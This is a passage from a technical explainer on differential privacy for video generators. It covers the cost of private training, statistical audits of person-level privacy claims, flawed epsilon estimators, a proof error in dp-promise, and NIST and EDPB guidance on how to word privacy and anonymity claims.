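Both image comparisons cover only still pictures, and the private video models of Luo and colleagues classify actions instead of generating footage. Estimates of the quality loss for a video generator are therefore extrapolated from much smaller problems.

The first difficulty is model size. CogVideoX-2b, the video generator from the copying experiments, has about two billion parameters, a thousand times as many as the face generator of Dockhorn and colleagues. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it is about 33 times as long here. To keep the same signal-to-noise ratio, a developer would need batches 33 times as large, or about 68,000 clips instead of 2,048. If each clip came from a different person, a single batch would include two thirds of the people in the toy dataset.

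Large models can be trained privately. VaultGemma, for example, has a billion parameters. But its delta of about one in nine billion suggests that its training text held billions of protected sequences, and no collection of footage shows billions of people. Larger networks have helped image generators little so far. When Gong and colleagues increased PrivImage's network from 3.8 million to 44.2 million parameters on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 79.5%.

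Memory is another obstacle, because DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for every record. At four bytes per parameter, the gradients of 4,096 images take 62 gigabytes for a network of 3.8 million parameters, and FETA-Pro's training peaked at 96 gigabytes. For a network of two billion parameters, the gradients of 4,096 clips would take about 33 terabytes. A developer can process a few clips at a time and add up the clipped gradients, which saves memory but takes longer. FETA-Pro already took 54 hours on a server with four graphics cards to learn faces of 32 by 32 pixels.

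Adjusting only a small part of a public model avoids much of this, since only the adjusted parameters need gradients and noise. DP-LDM and DP-LoRA, two methods in the DPImageBench comparison, work this way. On CelebA at 128 by 128 pixels, classifiers trained on their images were the most accurate, at 83.6% and 78.0%, although the images had worse FIDs (156 and 170) than PrivImage's.

The last difficulty is that video datasets have few people relative to clips. By the rule above, the extra noise for a person-level guarantee is proportional to the average number of clips per person, which is about 12 for OmniHuman and 185 for VoxCeleb2. A batch of 4,096 people would include two thirds of VoxCeleb2's celebrities, so random sampling would do little to hide who was included. More footage of the same celebrities would not help much, for the reasons Levy and colleagues give. Adding people would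 help because it would lower the sampling rate and give the model new faces to learn from.

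## Auditing a model and wording its privacy claim

A privacy guarantee describes a training procedure, and it may not hold if the developer makes a mistake in the proof, the software or the labels that link clips to people. An audit checks the procedure by attacking a model trained with it. If the attack succeeds more often than the stated epsilon allows, the guarantee is false.

### From an attack to a lower bound on epsilon

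Suppose an attacker must decide for each of many people whether their clips were in the training data. A guarantee for each person limits the attacker's false-positive rate (FPR) and true-positive rate (TPR) just as a guarantee for each record does:

FPR + e^ε · (1 − TPR) ≥ 1 − δ

(1 − TPR) + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ

Solving each inequality for epsilon turns measured error rates into a lower bound:

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FPR) / (1 − TPR))

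ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The auditor uses the larger value. Most attacks on generators detect a minority of people with few false alarms, and for those attacks the lower line gives the larger value.

Suppose an attack flags 100 of 500 people who were in the training data and five of 500 who were not. Its TPR is 20% and its FPR is 1%. With a tiny delta, the estimated lower bound on epsilon is ln(20), or about 3.0. But the low FPR could be luck, because an attack with a true FPR of 2% would produce five or fewer false alarms about one time in 15.

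The auditor therefore replaces each rate with a confidence limit. The usual method, named after Clopper and Pearson, finds the highest FPR that would still produce so few false alarms 2.5% of the time, which is 2.32% here. The matching lower limit for the TPR is 16.6%. Both limits hold together with at least 95% confidence, and they give

ε ≥ ln(0.166 / 0.0232) ≈ 1.97

This refutes a person-level claim with an epsilon of 1. No audit of this size could refute a claim with an epsilon of 8, because even an attack that made no errors on the 1,000 people would only show that epsilon is at least 4.9.

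The result does not contradict a clip-level guarantee either. With a μ of 0.5 per clip, group privacy allows an epsilon of 36 for a person with ten clips. Detecting people refutes a clip-level claim only if the attack performs better than the group guarantee allows for the number of clips those people have.

A failed attack doesn't show that a training procedure is private. If the attack does no better than guessing, it gives a lower bound of zero on epsilon, which holds for every procedure. Even a procedure that publishes its training footage would get this result if the attack ignored the footage. Only a proof can put an upper limit on epsilon.

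### The steps of a person-level audit

An audit of a person-level guarantee combines these statistics with the user-inference test described earlier:

1. Write down the claim under test, with its unit, epsilon and delta, and choose a confidence level.
2. Pick a pool of people, perhaps 2,000 of the 100,000 in the toy dataset, and check by hand which clips show them. Hold back a few clips of each person, taken from separate source videos.
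3. Toss a fair coin for each person. On heads, all of that person's remaining clips may enter training. On tails, none may.
4. Train the model exactly as planned, with the same cap, sampling and noise.
5. Split the pool at random into 1,000 development people and 1,000 test people. Use the development people to build the attack, for instance by comparing how well the new model and a reference model restore the held-back clips, and to choose a threshold.
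6. Fix the attack and the threshold, then run them once on the test people.
7. Count the errors and compute the bound.

Random assignment by coin flip removes the weakness in the video membership tests, where clips used in training and clips left out came from different collections. With the coin flip, the two groups differ only by chance.

The hand-checked links matter because the training labels may be wrong. If the software filed the newsreader under five labels and the auditor leaves out only one, most of her clips stay in the training data while the auditor counts her as absent. When the attack correctly detects her, the auditor records a false positive and misses the error the audit should have found.

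Any attack gives a valid lower bound on a person-level epsilon, even one that uses the training clips. An attack with held-back footage tests the risk that matters most to a person who recurs, that somebody can detect that she was in the training data using material the developer never had. The people tested should include some at the contribution bound, since the noise has to hide them and an attack on people with one clip each would probably find less.

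Step 7 has a statistical problem. The confidence limits in the worked example assume that the verdicts are independent, as they would be if the developer trained a new model for each person. Training a video generator 1,000 times is impractical, and with a single model all the verdicts depend on the same weights.

A different count avoids this assumption. If delta is zero, seeing the model can raise the odds that a person was included from even to at most e^ε to 1, even for an attacker who knows how all the other coins fell. So each time the attacker calls someone present, the chance of being right is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). In the example, the attacker called 105 people present and was right about 100. If each call had less than a 90% chance of being right, the attacker would get 100 or more right less than 5% of the time. A 90% chance requires an epsilon of at least 2.2. When delta is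 above zero, the calculation needs a correction that grows with the number of people tested.

### Four ways to read an epsilon off a face

Several published methods skip these steps and calculate an "epsilon" directly from face embeddings. *Picture the Epsilon* (Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues, 2026) examines when such a number is evidence about differential privacy.

The audited system is simpler than a trained model. It transforms a photograph of one of two people and releases a single image, and the attacker must decide which of the two was in the photograph. The private input is that person's identity, and any two people count as neighbours. The results therefore do not measure what a generator reveals about its training data, although the auditing problem is the same.

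They compared four methods:

- GaussMech divides the distance between two people's average embeddings by the variation within each person's embeddings, then applies a formula for Gaussian noise.
- KDE-LR estimates how each of the 512 numbers in an embedding is distributed for each person, finds the largest log ratio between the two estimates, and adds up the 512 results.
- MMD-TV measures the distance between the two sets of embeddings as a whole and converts it with a proven inequality.
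- ROC-HT trains a classifier to tell the two people apart and applies the error-rate inequalities above.

To find out which of these methods to trust, they built a benchmark without faces. Each of 400 invented identities had a fixed list of 512 numbers, and a mechanism released the list with added noise, so the exact epsilon for every pair was known. In one setting, every identity had the same list, so the true epsilon was zero. The table shows what the methods returned in that setting. For ROC-HT, it separates results where the threshold was chosen on the same data used to calculate the error rates from results where the classifier and threshold were fixed first and then tested on unused data.

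| Method | Result with 30 samples per identity | Result with 300 samples per identity |
|---|---|---|
| GaussMech | 28.6 | 9.0 |
| KDE-LR | 1,526 | 962 |
| MMD-TV | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| ROC-HT, threshold chosen on the same data | Infinite for about 29 of 40 pairs | Infinite for about 21 of 40 pairs |
| ROC-HT, fixed rule on unused data | 0 | 0 |

GaussMech fails because the averages of two random samples are never exactly equal, and small gaps in 512 coordinates add up to a large distance. The infinite values come from dividing by a measured FPR of zero. With a strict enough threshold, the classifier may flag one sample from the correct person and none from the other, even though it is only guessing.

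MMD-TV is not a lower bound on epsilon, although it looks accurate when the true epsilon is zero. When the true epsilon was above zero, MMD-TV was typically about a thousandth of it. But in 18 of 3,060 results where the true epsilon was 1 or less, it was too high, once by a factor of almost two.

Only the fixed rule on unused data gave a valid lower bound, which never exceeded the true value in 14,400 evaluations. However, the bound was often uninformative. With Gaussian noise and 30 samples per identity, the classifier gave a bound above zero for at least half the pairs only when the mechanism's epsilon reached 64. With 100 samples per identity, this happened at an epsilon of 16.

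The researchers then tried the methods on FaceFusion, which swaps faces in photographs, and InstantID, which generates pictures from a reference photograph. Neither tool comes with a differential privacy claim. For people in the photo collection VGGFace2, with about 30 test images each, all 20 pairs had bounds above zero and 15 had bounds above 1. For people in CelebA, with only nine or ten test images each, all 20 bounds were zero, although the classifier made no test errors on 11 of the pairs. Because the audit corrected for testing 40 pairs in total, even a perfect score on ten images per person gave a bound of zero, while a perfect score on 30 gave a bound of 1.28.

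These face results also assume that the images are independent samples, which the incomplete records of how the researchers generated them cannot confirm.

### An error in the proof

A privacy claim can be wrong because of a mistake in the mathematics. Gong and colleagues argue that dp-promise, a published method for training private diffusion models, does not strictly satisfy differential privacy, and they included the argument in their benchmark to keep others from misusing the method. DPGEN, an earlier image generator, had the same kind of problem, as its method turned out not to satisfy differential privacy for any epsilon.

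dp-promise was designed to add less noise to the gradients by counting the noise that diffusion training already adds to every image. That noise would protect an image if training used only the noisy version. But the network learns to predict the noise, so the loss uses both the noisy image and the noise, and anyone with both can recover the original by subtraction. Computing the gradient is therefore not post-processing of a private output, and the diffusion noise cannot count towards the privacy guarantee.

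A weak audit could miss an error like this, and a sound proof would not reveal a bug in the data pipeline. Someone judging a guarantee needs to know both how the developer calculated it and how the model performed under attack.

### What a complete claim contains

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on judging claims of differential privacy. When it announced the final version, NIST gave the example of a vendor who might promise that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. The draft, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), treats the privacy unit as in many ways more important than epsilon.

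Their example is a coffee shop that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit of privacy is a single sale, the published total may reveal that this customer bought more than 200 lattes rather than fewer than 30. They suggest writing each possible harm as a pair of situations that an attacker wants to tell apart, then checking whether the corresponding datasets are neighbours under the chosen unit. If they are not, the guarantee does not address that harm.

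Under a clip-level guarantee, two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one of the newsreader's clips, but not if one contains all her footage and the other contains none. Near and Darais call protection for each individual the safest default. They accept weaker units only if the developer assesses whether the guarantee still covers the harms that matter.

A claim about a video generator needs six pieces of information:

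- The unit, including whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a unit or by replacing one.
- Epsilon and delta, with the parameters behind them, such as μ or the noise multiplier, number of steps and sampling rate. Near and Darais ask for the original parameters so that others can convert the guarantee to a different delta.
- The largest number of records per person that entered training. For a clip-level guarantee, this is the number the reader needs for the group calculation.
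- How the developer linked clips to people, and how many links a hand check found to be missing or wrong.
- The data outside the guarantee, such as public images used for pretraining, the footage behind a compression network, earlier versions of the model and tuning runs.
- The accounting method, including how training sampled the data and whether an audit tested the result.

Suppose a company trains a generator on the toy dataset and advertises: "Our model uses differential privacy with an epsilon of 2.25, so everyone in our footage is protected." The statement gives an epsilon without a unit or a delta, and it draws a conclusion that a clip-level guarantee cannot support. A complete version might read:

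> The company trained this generator with differential privacy for each clip of about eight seconds, not for each person. For adding or removing one clip, epsilon is 2.25 at a delta of one in a million (μ = 0.5). Face and voice clustering found ten clips per person on average and 1,000 for the person who appears most. The clustering missed 2% of clips in a hand-checked sample. For a person with ten clips, epsilon is 36, which gives almost no protection, and people with more clips have even less. The guarantee covers all tuning runs, but not the public image model that the company started from or the network that compresses frames. The company sampled clips independently and used exact accounting for Gaussian noise. It has not audited the model.

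The second version is less attractive, but a person who appears once can rely on it, and the newsreader can see that she should not. If the company had sampled people instead, with a noise multiplier of 6.5, it could have stated an epsilon of 8 for everything filed under one person. That guarantee would be better for her despite the larger epsilon. Under it, an attacker who tolerated 1% false positives could detect at most about a fifth of the people in the data, as long as the labels were right.

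If a privacy claim names no unit, the unit is probably a single record, since that is what the standard software uses. If the claim says "user-level", the user may be the account that uploaded the footage. Without a cap or a count of clips per person, a reader can't work out what a clip-level epsilon means for an individual. Two epsilons are comparable only if the units match and the deltas are equal.

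### When European regulators treat a model as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, does not apply to anonymous data, which gives developers in Europe a legal reason to make the strong claim that a trained model is anonymous. In 2024, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's national privacy regulators, when that claim holds.

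According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if, for every person in that data, it is very unlikely that somebody extracts the person's data from the model itself or that the data appears in answers to queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can reach.

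The words "any person" make it hard to rely on a clip-level guarantee, because that guarantee sets no useful limit for the newsreader's 1,000 clips. The developer would need other evidence that nobody could obtain her data from the model. The EDPB lists differential privacy among the techniques that regulators should look for, but says that using or omitting any listed measure does not settle the question. A person-level guarantee is much stronger evidence because it covers her, though it does not cover the public images used for pretraining.

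A thorough attack that finds nothing can support the developer's legal case, which depends on whether extraction is very unlikely using reasonable means, but it does not prove anything about epsilon.

Some models could not be called anonymous whatever their privacy guarantee. The EDPB considers that a model adapted to a person's voice recordings to mimic that voice cannot be anonymous, and neither can any model designed to supply personal data from its training set when asked about a particular person. A generator that its developer adapted to draw the newsreader on request would probably not count as anonymous either.

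The EDPB's newer *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are closer still to a person-level definition. They are a draft, open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The board proposes testing whether an inference about someone depends on that person's data by comparing the result with what the same process produces after all of their data is removed. If the inference works equally well both ways, it comes from knowledge about the wider population. Person-level differential privacy uses the same comparison, but it limits the change in every outcome, while the draft's test covers only whether one inference still works.

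The draft also uses "record" differently from most papers on private training. For the EDPB, a record is everything in the data known to relate to one individual, including images. If the developer had linked the newsreader's 1,000 clips, they would form a single record. A company that tells a European regulator it has "record-level" privacy, when it means clip-level, could be understood as promising far more than it has proved.

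The protection must work for everyone in the dataset, though it need not work equally well for all of them. An identification method can count as successful even if it works against only one person. Under the draft, companies should not call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people in it remain identifiable.
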